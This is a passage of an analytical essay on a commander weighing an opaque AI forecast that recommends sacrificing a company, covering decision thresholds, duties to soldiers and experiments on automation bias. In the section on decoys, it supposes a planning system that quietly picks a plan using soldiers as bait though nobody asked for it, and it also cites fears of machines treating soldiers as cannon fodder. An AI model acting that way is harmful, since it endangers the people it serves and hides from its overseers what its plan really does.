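The patrol has to gather evidence that the system did not already use. If it reports the same decoys from the same angle as the drone, she learns nothing new. The enemy can also put real bridging equipment at a crossing he does not intend to use. If he does this in 40% of the cases where he attacks elsewhere, a sighting raises the probability only to 0.50. She should then refuse whatever the patrol reports, so there is no point in sending it. A better check would be something hard to fake, such as whether the enemy's reserves have moved.

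### What a delay is worth

The value of information is how much it improves the decision. If the probability that the system is right is one third, the commander's best choice without further information is to refuse, with about 93 expected deaths. If she could learn for certain where the attack was coming, she would leave the company when the system was right, with 80 deaths, and take it along when the system was wrong, with 40. That averages about 53 deaths, 40 fewer than if she refuses without further information. A delay that brings certainty is therefore worth it if it causes fewer than 40 expected deaths.

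No patrol can give the commander certainty, but one that finds bridging equipment 80% of the time would reduce expected deaths by about 15. If waiting causes ten deaths an hour, the commander can wait about an hour and a half for the patrol before the delay causes more deaths than the patrol would prevent.

Information is most valuable when the probability is close to her threshold. When two independent systems have agreed and the probability is 0.69, perfect information would prevent 80 expected deaths, twice as many as before, so their agreement should not end the checking. At 0.95, perfect information would prevent only 13, and even a short delay may cause more deaths than that.

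Many officers distrust delay on principle. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and many of his readers concluded that the faster side wins. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, cite critics who think this idea suits air combat better than fighting in cities, where a quick bad decision can be worse than a late one. Hill and Blair worry about a different delay, citing a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning an AI system's logic. At the crossing, such questions might take all night and produce only a plausible explanation, so the commander would do better to spend the time on the patrol.

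She may be able to act now and still wait for the patrol's report. The company can stop at the crossing with its vehicles while the rest of the column passes, and this becomes a sacrifice only when the enemy can cut the road behind it. At dusk she could order the company to hold until four in the morning and then rejoin the brigade unless the patrol has found bridging equipment. Gunners do something similar when they fire single rounds before committing the whole battery.

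Before committing the company in stages, she should decide on the deadline, the sign that would justify staying, and what the company does if the radio fails. At a probability of one third, the company should leave if it hears nothing, because otherwise a broken radio would have the same effect as an order to sacrifice the company. The enemy may still arrive early and cut the road, and a commander who has seen nothing by four may be tempted to wait until five, and then until six. Sending a smaller force first is not always a safe compromise, since 30 soldiers might die at the crossing without delaying the enemy.

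Sometimes there is no time for these checks. The patrol may not be able to return before the company's last chance to stop at the crossing, or each hour of waiting may do more harm than the patrol could prevent. While the commander hesitates, the company is also moving away from the crossing with everyone else, and after a certain point she has refused the advice without deciding to. She then has to use the probability she has, which means refusing the advice at 0.33 and following it at 0.77. Much of the work could have been done before the withdrawal, though, including testing how far the two systems' errors overlap and listing the signs to look for.

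### Options instead of a verdict

French and Lindsay want military AI to act as an "option generator" that presents several courses of action with the advantages and disadvantages of each and leaves the choice to people. They would never allow a system to offer only one, because people tend to treat a single option as authoritative. They also hope a list would help officers who, under stress, see only two choices when more exist.

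Besides leaving the company at the crossing or taking it along, the list might include destroying the approaches. A good third option might save more lives than a better estimate of the probability.

The evidence against single recommendations is fairly strong. In *War and Technology*, French describes two studies of pilots who received a computer-generated route. In one, 40% reasoned less or not at all when the situation was uncertain and deferred to mistaken recommendations, although they had tools for exploring alternatives. In the other, the pilots could always have improved the route significantly but tended to accept it as it was. The pilots in both studies received only one plan, so the studies don't establish that people reason better when a computer offers them four.

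Whoever chooses the options can still steer the commander. If the system offers only rear guards of 120, 60 and 30 soldiers, every option leaves someone behind. The order could matter too, since a tired officer may read the first option carefully and skim the rest. The descriptions may also all depend on the same forecast. If the system wrongly expects the attack at the crossing, it will list many disadvantages for every plan that leaves the crossing empty.

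Some of this is easy to reduce. The staff could write down its own options before seeing the system's. The list could always include taking everyone along, and the software could shuffle the order of the options. For each option, the system could show the expected deaths if the attack comes at the crossing and if it comes elsewhere, and show the probability of an attack separately. The commander could then substitute her own probability and see whether the best option changes.

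A system that only lists options would leave out its estimate of how likely the attack is, which she needs. If it ranks the options or prints the probability, it comes close to giving a verdict again. French and Lindsay accept losing the estimate because they hold that AI advice should never take precedence over human judgment, instinct and experience. That seems too strong when a system has a good record on this kind of question. If its warnings are right 77% of the time and the staff's instinct is to ignore them, following that instinct leads to about 32 more expected deaths than taking the advice.

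## What a commander owes the soldiers who would be sacrificed

Even if the commander were sure that leaving the company would save lives overall, she would still be choosing 120 people to bear most of the danger for the other 2,880. Officers gave orders like this long before software could recommend them, so whether an AI recommendation can justify one depends partly on what justifies such orders when no AI is involved.

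### What soldiers have agreed to

In *Two Kinds of Military Responsibility*, Walzer (1981) says a field commander is responsible upward to her own commanders and, through them, to the people she has pledged to protect. He says she is also responsible downward to every one of the soldiers she commands, who suffer for her failures and often for her successes too. If she is responsible to each soldier, she can't justify herself to the company merely by pointing out how well the rest of the brigade did.

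One possible justification for the sacrifice is that the soldiers agreed to it. The British general John Hackett described soldiers as accepting an "unlimited liability". Simpson thinks that recruits to a professional army consent to high personal risk when they join, and that their consent is no longer relevant once they deploy. An army could hardly work otherwise, because units allowed to vote on their orders would often choose to leave.

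But recruits who agree to high risk do not agree to every possible order, so enlistment gives a commander authority to impose serious risks only on certain conditions. Recruits presumably expect their officers to be competent and to risk soldiers' lives only for something that matters. A commander who left the company at the crossing to win a bet would wrong its soldiers, even though they had enlisted.

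Conscripts never gave this consent. A state can argue that citizens have a duty to share in its defence, but that argument depends on the burden being necessary and fairly shared. An order to a conscript therefore has to be justified by meeting those two conditions, without appeal to consent. Many armies mix volunteers and conscripts in the same company, and few people would say a commander may take less care with the volunteers. So consent probably does less to justify ordinary orders than it first seems to.

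When death was very likely, armies sometimes asked for fresh consent. In European sieges, the first party to storm a breach in the walls, called the "forlorn hope", was often made up of volunteers who hoped for promotion if they lived. The commander could ask for volunteers too, but 120 soldiers from different companies would fight worse than a company that had trained together, and some would volunteer only because their friends were watching.

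The other condition is necessity. Simpson says superiors have a duty of care to expose soldiers only to the risk necessary for the military as a whole to achieve its campaign objectives. If a minefield or a smaller rear guard would protect the column just as well, leaving the whole company behind imposes unnecessary risk. The system's top ranking for a plan can't show that the risk is necessary, because the system may never have evaluated a minefield as an alternative.

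US Army doctrine turns the same idea into a procedure. Staffs rate each hazard by how likely and how severe it is, look for ways to reduce it, and rate the remaining risk on four levels from low to extremely high. Under the doctrine, commanders should accept no unnecessary risk and make each risk decision at the appropriate level, so senior commanders generally reserve decisions about the highest risks for themselves. A plan that gives each soldier a two-in-three chance of dying is clearly an extremely high risk. The brigade commander may therefore need approval from her division commander, who may know better how much depends on the brigade reaching the new line. But he can't see the grounds for the forecast any better than she can, and approving the amount of risk doesn't settle who should bear it.

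### Danger, near-certain death and decoys

If the staff expects six of 120 soldiers to die in an assault, each has a 95% chance of surviving and can reasonably expect to come back. At the crossing, each has a one in three chance of surviving. No sharp line separates these orders, but the second is much closer to asking soldiers to give up their lives rather than risk them. It needs a much better justification, and the soldiers' general consent to danger does less to justify it.

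A unit can be lost while most of its soldiers survive. In May 1940 the British government ordered the garrison of Calais to fight on without evacuation, hoping to keep German forces away from Dunkirk. The Germans took the town, but most of the garrison survived as prisoners. The commander at the crossing could give the company's captain permission in advance to surrender once the column is clear. That permission might save more of the soldiers than any improvement in the forecast.

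A rear guard helps by stopping the enemy, and the plan works just as well if all its soldiers survive, whereas a decoy in the same position helps by drawing an attack onto itself. At Leyte Gulf in October 1944, the Japanese admiral Jisaburo Ozawa used his carriers, which had few aircraft left, to lure the main American carrier force away from the landing area. He expected to lose his whole fleet, and did lose all four carriers.

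Ozawa knew he was the bait. A commander who uses a company as bait without telling its soldiers exploits the danger they are in and deceives them about what they are doing. Many people would think this worse than leaving a rear guard, even if the same number died. Commanders are also more tempted to keep the plan from a decoy than from a rear guard, because soldiers who know they are bait may act differently, and those who are captured may reveal the plan.

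If the recommendation is opaque, the commander may not know which of these orders she is giving. The system predicts that the main attack will come at the crossing, but that may be because the plan puts a weak company there. A planner that ranks plans only by the brigade's chance of escape could choose one that uses the company as bait, even if nobody asked for that. She can test this by rerunning the forecast with the crossing empty. If the predicted attack moves elsewhere, the company is probably bait, and she also needs to revise her estimate of how many would die if she took the company along.

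### Whether the deaths may be added up

The threshold of 0.68 came from adding up expected deaths across the brigade, which hides how unequally the plan treats people. Suppose that the system has an 80% chance of being right, and that 80 of the company die whether it is right or wrong. The risks are then:

| | Each soldier in the company | Each soldier in the rest of the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death if the company stays | 67% | 1.5% |
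| Chance of death if the company comes along | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Leaving the company adds about 73 expected deaths within it and prevents about 117 elsewhere, for a net saving of 44.

On the aggregative view, the commander should add up the deaths and choose the smaller total, because a life counts the same in every unit. It is easy to resist this view just because we care more about victims we can identify. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people will give far more to save one identified child than to prevent deaths among people nobody can name in advance. The commander knows the company's captain and will see his soldiers digging in, but nobody can say who in the column will live because of them. The soldiers in the column have names and families too, and not knowing which of them would die is no reason to count their lives for less.

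She doesn't know which 80 soldiers in the company will die, either. The company differs because the plan concentrates the risk on its soldiers, and that seems a better reason to hesitate.

Under the contractualism that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them together. A soldier in the company can object that staying raises his chance of death by 61 percentage points. If the commander takes the company along, nobody else can object to an increase of more than four points. Judged by these chances, the commander should take the company along, however many soldiers the small increases would eventually kill. That would rule out many rear guards, including some that most people think justified.

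Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's chances or outcomes, and comparing outcomes gives a different answer at the crossing. Soldiers will probably die whichever order the commander gives, and each one who dies loses the same thing. When objections are equally strong, Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to decide, which could justify leaving the company behind.

The disagreement matters less before anyone knows which company will stay. If every soldier were equally likely to be in it, each would have a 4.1% chance of dying under a policy of following this advice and a 5.6% chance under a policy of refusing it, so everyone would have reason to prefer following. Each soldier's risk would be the total expected deaths divided by 3,000, so the policy with the fewest expected deaths would also be the safest for each soldier.

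The philosopher Johann Frick points out a problem with this reasoning in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). It would let a state choose citizens by lot for deadly medical experiments, as long as the results saved more people than the experiments killed. Everyone's chances of survival would improve before the draw, but those chosen could still object to being experimented on. Volunteer soldiers differ from those citizens because they have accepted a duty to carry out such orders. Conscripts have a stronger complaint than volunteers because they did not choose to enlist.

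The draw would not be random in practice. A system might keep choosing units that are already weak, because losing them hurts the brigade least, or the most reliable ones, because they hold out longest. Nobody could see such a pattern in one recommendation, but an army could look for it by running the system on several hundred exercises and counting how often it gives each kind of unit the worst task.

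A commander who finds neither theory fully convincing could give extra weight to deaths in the company. At an 80% probability of attack, the order causes 73 extra deaths in the company and prevents 117 elsewhere. If she counts the 73 deaths double, they outweigh the 117, and her threshold for giving the order rises from 0.68 to about 0.88. If she counts them more than about 2.7 times, she could never give the order, even if she knew for certain that the attack was coming. Some extra weight seems reasonable when an order concentrates so much risk on a few people. But at 80%, counting their deaths double would lead her to refuse, and 44 more soldiers would die on average.

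### Simpson's duty to comply

Simpson argues that commanders may have a duty to follow advice they can't understand. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Surprising advice shifts risk from some of a force's soldiers to others.
2. Commanders must achieve their objective while keeping the risk to their own people and to civilians as low as they can.
3. They may not give up better results for "softer" values, such as being able to explain a decision.
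4. So if a system's recommendations let them do this better, and their military knows it, they must comply.

Surprising advice shifts risk, so a duty to comply with it may be a duty to endanger a particular group. Simpson thinks an army may not use autonomous weapons to protect its own soldiers by putting more risk on people who are not liable to attack, such as civilians. He is more permissive about moving risk between soldiers. That difference is defensible, because soldiers have accepted risks that civilians have not. But if commanders owe something to each soldier, they need a fair reason for choosing who bears the risk, as well as a duty to keep the total risk low.

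The meaning of "better" is also unclear when the two goals in the second premise conflict. A plan that raises the chance of success and lowers expected losses is plainly better. But if the system would leave the company behind to raise the brigade's chance of escape by one percentage point, somebody has to decide whether that is worth 80 lives. A duty to reduce risk doesn't settle that question, so it can't require her to accept the system's answer.

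The argument depends most on the word "known". Simpson himself says that nobody can know in advance whether a particular surprising plan is less risky than the plans humans would have chosen. Nobody can know afterwards either, because only one plan gets carried out. A military could know the system's general record, but a system that is right 94.5% of the time can still be wrong in a third of its warnings about crossings the staff has dismissed.

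The military would therefore need to know specifically that commanders who follow this system when it contradicts their staffs lose fewer soldiers than commanders who refuse. It could partly establish this by giving the same simulated withdrawals to two groups of headquarters, telling one group to follow such advice and the other to refuse it, and comparing the losses. If realistic trials showed that following the advice saved soldiers, commanders would have a strong duty to follow it. An officer who refused because she disliked being corrected by software would be risking soldiers' lives out of pride.

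Simpson adds that the commander must first confirm that the context suits the system, and after that she can do little except accept its advice. But if the enemy sets up decoys, confirming the context may take most of her effort.

His condition is too strict in one respect. The commander rarely knows that the advice is better, but she may have good evidence that it has an 80% chance of being right. If the stakes are as her staff estimates, and she has looked for plans that would lose fewer soldiers and has a fair reason for choosing this company, that evidence is already a strong reason to follow the advice. The duty should grow with the evidence rather than begin only when she knows the advice is better.

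### Whether soldiers have a claim to reasons

Simpson claims that a commander, unlike a patient, may not refuse good advice just because it comes without an explanation. This claim rests partly on consent, because soldiers gave up their say when they joined.

He is right that she may not let her soldiers die for the sake of an explanation. But people can be owed reasons for a decision even if they can't veto it. A judge owes a convicted man the reasons for his sentence, even though the man can't refuse it. Enlistment removes the soldiers' veto, but they may still have a claim to be told why they are staying.

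The opposing view is that soldiers are owed reasons that a human can state and defend. Perhaps the commander can offer some. She could tell the captain that 77 of every 100 similar warnings in tests were right, that holding the crossing should save about 120 soldiers overall if this one is right too, and that she has looked for a plan that would lose fewer lives and found none. These are real reasons, and she can defend them without knowing how the system made its forecast.

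Soldiers have always had to take some reasons on trust. A captain seldom sees the intelligence behind his orders, but usually someone above him has seen it and could recognise a mistake in it. At the crossing, nobody has seen the reasons behind the AI's forecast, so the company is relying on the record of past forecasts rather than on anyone's understanding of this one.

If the captain knows that his company is staying because the enemy has bridging equipment on the far bank, and he sees the equipment drive away, he can report that the reason for staying has gone. Armies teach officers to explain the purpose of an order partly so that subordinates can adapt when the situation changes. If the order rests on an opaque forecast, the captain can't tell when the grounds for the forecast have disappeared. The commander can partly make up for this by telling him exactly what the company is protecting,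 when its task ends and what would justify leaving early.

Soldiers could also make the patient's choice in advance. An army could promise recruits that it would never give a sacrifice order based on a forecast no human can explain. If consent at enlistment matters as much as Simpson says, a promise made at enlistment should matter too. But each time a commander refused advice like this at an 80% probability, the expected death toll would rise by 44. Recruits might not want the promise once they saw the figures, and the civilians who depend on the army would also have reason to object.

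### Practical wisdom

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, raise a different worry about following good advice. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in a particular situation. People acquire this ability through repeated practice, so commanders who habitually defer to a system may lose their judgment even if the system improves their decisions.

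French and Lindsay make a similar argument with a comparison to the US Navy. The Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars after satellite navigation became standard, then restored it. The skill was a useful backup and helped sailors notice when the electronic system was wrong. A commander with little practice in weighing lives against a mission might likewise miss that a system is using her soldiers as bait.

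This seems plausible, but neither work measures any loss of judgment among officers who use decision-support systems. Sacrifice orders are also too rare for any officer to maintain her judgment by making them. She would form her habits on routine choices about routes and fuel. She could defer to the software on hundreds of those choices without serious consequences, and then defer to it again at the crossing.

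Ringquist and Thompson also compare defaulting to a system's quick, technically correct answer with what Aristotle called weakness of will. The comparison fits a tired officer who accepts an answer she thinks she ought to check, but not a commander who has considered the system's record and concluded that it is more likely to be right than she is. They also say that routinely ignoring useful tools would show a lack of prudence.

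A commander's need for practice justifies training before a war, but not refusing good advice during one, because the company and the column should not be put at risk for the commander's education. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to train both with AI and without it, and to train against relying on it too much. An exercise could require them to decide, before seeing the AI's recommendation, whether to sacrifice the company, and then to defend their choice to an officer playing the company's captain.

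### Soldiers under machine command

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many future soldiers to take direction from machines. The military analyst Paul Scharre had compared humans directing machines to a centaur, which has a human head on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke prefer the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, because AI is improving faster at planning than robots are at moving through mud or loading weapons. Amazon's warehouses already work somewhat like this, with software directing workers to the goods they need to collect.

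The brigade has a human commander, so it is not formally a minotaur. But Sparrow and Henschke think a team becomes one in practice if the human is unlikely to overrule the machine, and that advice can come to have the force of an order. Simpson's duty to comply could give recommendations that force. If the commander had to follow every recommendation from an approved system, the company would in practice be taking its orders from the software, even though she formally issued them.

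Sparrow and Henschke see a strong moral case for machine-directed teams. If machine direction wins battles and avoids unnecessary deaths, a country fighting for a just cause has reason to use it, and so does a commander who wants to protect her soldiers. One objection they consider is that a machine might use soldiers as cannon fodder, for instance to clear the way for a more powerful unmanned system. They think evidence that machine-led forces win and suffer fewer deaths should eventually answer this fear, but it can't answer the objection that machines should not make such decisions at all.

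One version of that objection draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as tools, because human beings have free will that deserves respect. It is hard to see how a machine could show that respect. Another version draws on the republican tradition, which holds that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power, meaning power that doesn't have to answer to their interests. A machine's power over soldiers may always be arbitrary, because a machine can't give and weigh reasons with others.

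Sparrow and Henschke accept that both objections have merit, but reply that human command is open to much the same objections. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes, and military necessity sometimes leads officers to treat them in ways that the soldiers' own interests could not justify. This is a good answer to the Kantian objection, since a caring general's order can kill a soldier just as surely as a machine's. It is less convincing against the republican objection, because a captain can question a human commander and an army can require the commander to defend her order under rules she understands, so her power, though large, need not be arbitrary.

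Sparrow and Henschke don't manage to dismiss the feeling that putting people under machines implies that machines matter more. That feeling would be hard to dismiss if the system left the company behind to save a column of expensive drones. When the aim is to save other soldiers, the order doesn't imply anything about the worth of machines. Whether the commander has made the decision herself matters more. If she has judged the probability, the alternatives and the fairness of choosing this company, and would have refused had she found any of them unacceptable, a human being has decided that the company should stay. If she has merely passed on the recommendation, the company's soldiers have a real grievance, even if the forecast turns out to be right.

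### What to tell the company

No public study seems to have examined whether soldiers obey a sacrifice order less willingly when they know a machine proposed it. History offers some evidence on the broader question of whether soldiers care about the reasons for an order. In 1917, after a failed offensive, soldiers in roughly half of the French army's divisions mutinied. Many refused to attack again but kept holding their trenches, so they seem to have objected less to danger than to dying for nothing.

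At Calais, the War Office first told Brigadier Claude Nicholson, the garrison's commander, that it had agreed in principle to an evacuation, then that he had to stay for the sake of Allied solidarity. Winston Churchill complained that such a lukewarm message was no way to get men to fight to the end. Nicholson then received a message that every hour his force held out helped the British army in France, and the garrison fought on until the Germans overran it. Heinz Guderian, whose corps attacked Calais, later claimed that the defence had made no difference at Dunkirk. A reason can help soldiers hold on even if it turns out to be mistaken, so a commander has to make sure she believes the reason she gives.

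If the commander presented the forecast as her staff's own, she could steady the company for one night, but the staff would know, survivors might find out, and companies later told to hold a position would wonder whether they had heard the truth. Soldiers also can't consent to serving under a system whose influence their officers conceal. The army should therefore explain before deployment that it uses such systems and how far commanders may rely on them, so that soldiers don't first learn this with the enemy an hour away.

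On the night itself, the captain at least should know that the warning came from the system and that the intelligence officer disagrees. He might lose confidence, or the enemy might capture him and learn how the brigade makes its forecasts. But he will be closer to the far bank than anyone else in the brigade, and if he knows the forecast is disputed, he has a good reason to send someone across to look.

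## How officers and others respond to machine advice

Even if an army has measured how often a system's warnings are right, its commanders may not use that figure to decide how far to trust them. Some will find the software impressive and follow it too readily, while others will resent it. An army needs to know which reaction is more common among its officers before it decides how to train them.

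### Two separate errors

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) link over-use and under-use to miscalibrated trust, a mismatch between what a person expects of a system and what it can do.

The same person can make both errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, so correcting one does not have to mean moving people towards the other. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, for example, the people who saw no explanation accepted about half of the model's wrong answers and rejected more than a third of its right ones. Changing how much they trusted the model would not have helped them tell which answers were right.

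The best system in the earlier test gave 90 true warnings and 27 false ones at 1,000 crossings that the staff had dismissed. If commanders follow 72 of the true warnings and 12 of the false ones, they lose 18 × 120 = 2,160 lives by refusing true warnings and 12 × 260 = 3,120 by following false ones, a total of 5,280. If the army then runs a course on the dangers of automation bias, commanders might follow only six of the false warnings but also only 54 of the true ones. That would halve the error that worried the army, but raise the number of lives lost by 600, to 5,880.

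A bad result doesn't prove that a commander made either error, since about 23% of even this system's warnings are wrong. Experiments on reliance often treat a bad result as proof of error by scoring every case of following wrong advice as automation bias.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their results in *What is Human in Judgment?* as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point used a guide to wing and tail shapes to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst offered advice after the cadets' first answer, and the cadets could change it.

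Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. These civilians were among 9,000 adults in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

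| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, in trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials where the AI was right. The adjusted rates exclude those trials and account for differences in practice scores, age, sex, AI background and beliefs about AI. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

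The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. The AI was right in about half the trials, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten of its right answers. It seems more likely that many cadets had already answered correctly, the AI agreed, and they were counted as rejecting its advice when they kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer. But with nine equally likely conditions, four of them with AI advice, five rounds would produce about 524 AI-advice trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians before any were excluded. The totals they analysed are close to these, so trials where the AI agreed may not have been removed.

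If that is what happened, the 44.4% is weak evidence about algorithm aversion, and it may even obscure a difference between the groups. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52%, so fewer cadets would have needed correcting. Since the two groups had similar overall rates of "rejection", the cadets may well have accepted correct advice more readily when they needed it.

The participants were also told how much testing each adviser had supposedly had. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For civilians, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' habit is a good one, because a commander should care more about an adviser's record than about whether it is a machine. But in this experiment the description did not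 indicate accuracy, since both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, no better than chance. A vendor's claim about testing could mislead an officer in the same way.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but they don't claim to have proved it. Nobody assigned people at random to attend West Point. Only 45% of the cadets invited took part, and the civilians had done the task three years earlier. The cadets knew much more about AI, but that knowledge did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether people were cadets or civilians.

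The experiment is also very different from the crossing. Nobody's life depended on the answers, the AI never proposed a surprising plan, and the participants were about 22 years old, not senior commanders. They could check the advice against a picture, which the brigade commander can't do. Her position is closer to that of participants in the five harder rounds, which were left out of the main comparison because an essential feature of the aircraft was hidden.

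The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, where people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm. If the system gave no warning and the staff therefore stopped watching the crossing, the brigade could lose the column without anyone following a wrong recommendation.

### Officers who distrust the machine

By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military study, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The study's two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of a real targeting system.

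*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives more detail about what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, but more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

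Preferring a human source is an error only if the machine is at least as reliable. The participants may reasonably have assumed that an intelligence officer had checked things the software had not. Closing the gap in approvals also doesn't show that the extra detail helped people tell good targets from bad ones, because more approvals aren't necessarily better decisions.

People may also behave differently in a study than in a war. A reader of Schneier on Security contrasted the findings with reports from Gaza that operators approved suggestions from the Israeli system Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, operators who approved suggestions quickly might have been following a policy rather than trusting the software.

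American officers have expressed mixed attitudes toward AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at once to measure how much each affects people's answers. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

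Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when the technology killed the most civilians. Officers trusted the technology more when it contributed a lot to the mission and when international rules governed it. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

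That attitude need not be algorithm aversion, because a commander can follow a warning that is right 77% of the time without fully trusting it. The officers' trust also depended heavily on who died, which seems more worrying. They appear to have used "trust" both for whether the technology worked and for whether they could accept its results. At the crossing, a commander who confused the two might doubt the forecast because acting on it would kill 80 soldiers. Her table of losses already includes those deaths, so if she also lowered her estimate of the probability because of them, she would count them twice and refuse too often.

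Lushenko's survey measured what officers said about trust, not whether they followed advice, and it did not reproduce the anxiety or lack of sleep of a real crisis. The scenarios varied how many soldiers the technology saved, but none included a machine that recommended sacrificing a unit.

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, gathered experts to work through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that suggested military actions and predicted the consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know more about the system. They needed to understand the reasons for its recommendations before they could have any confidence in it, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table.

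This seems to be the simulated crisis that Hill and Blair cite as a warning about delay, but the participants were specialists in technology and the region, not leaders, and nobody had to make a decision with real consequences. The exercise shows that knowledgeable people ask questions when they have time, but not whether a brigade commander would keep asking them with the enemy close behind.

Soldiers' attitudes may also depend on whom they expect others to blame. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that people will take less care if they can blame software.

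### The Patriot shootdowns and the *Vincennes*

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which is meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The first error came from an automated decision aid, and the units' standard practice of defaulting to automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to a shootdown.

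People let the machine's judgment stand when it was wrong, which is the argument for calling this automation bias. But an operator who leaves a weapon on automatic because his unit always does may have no opinion about its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues point out that if soldiers trust an algorithm more than it deserves because they are following procedures, the fault lies with the senior officers responsible for those procedures. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado also identified factors beyond the Patriot crew's trust in the machine, including the system's rules for classifying missiles, the crew's training, and the Tornado's identification equipment, which was probably not working.

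The USS *Vincennes* is the usual example of the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and helped the crew identify them. In Kahn and colleagues' account, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

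That account is probably too simple. The US military's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and sending a military one. The captain acted on what his crew told him, and Aegis had not displayed a clear message that the plane was an airliner. Critics also blamed the displays, which made it hard to see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Iran rejected the American explanation and maintained that the ship had fired deliberately.

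If the crew of the *Vincennes* misread the data, they needed better displays more than greater trust in computers. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it first appears, and the Patriot incidents are likewise weaker evidence of automation bias.

Still, an army can't fix both problems with one general instruction about how far to trust machines. An order to question the system might have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the *Vincennes* needed to look again at what their system already showed. Both crews were expecting an attack, which made a threatening interpretation easier to believe. At the crossing, the staff expects the attack to come somewhere else, which would lead them to dismiss the system's warning even if they had no particular feelings about software.

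### Time pressure, good records and who speaks first

People probably rely on advice more when they have less time, but the best evidence here can't isolate the effect of time pressure. In the nine-country study, Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. It is also sensible to rely more on an adviser when you can see less yourself, unless the adviser's view is limited too.

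Time pressure could also make headquarters staff less willing to voice doubts. One of the experts in the Taiwan exercise compared having an AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that analysts might hesitate to challenge such a system, especially when time is short. If the intelligence officer kept his doubts about the crossing to himself, the commander would lose one of the few independent opinions available to her.

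A long run of good advice makes people less likely to catch bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate system can still be the better choice. Suppose one system is wrong once in 100 cases and its users never notice, while another is wrong 20 times in 100 and its users catch 15 of the errors. Users of the first system follow one wrong recommendation, compared with five for users of the second, even though they are worse at checking.

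A system's good record may also come from cases unlike the one officers now face. After months of correct forecasts that no attack was coming, officers would be used to agreeing with the system but would have learned almost nothing about how reliable its rare warnings are.

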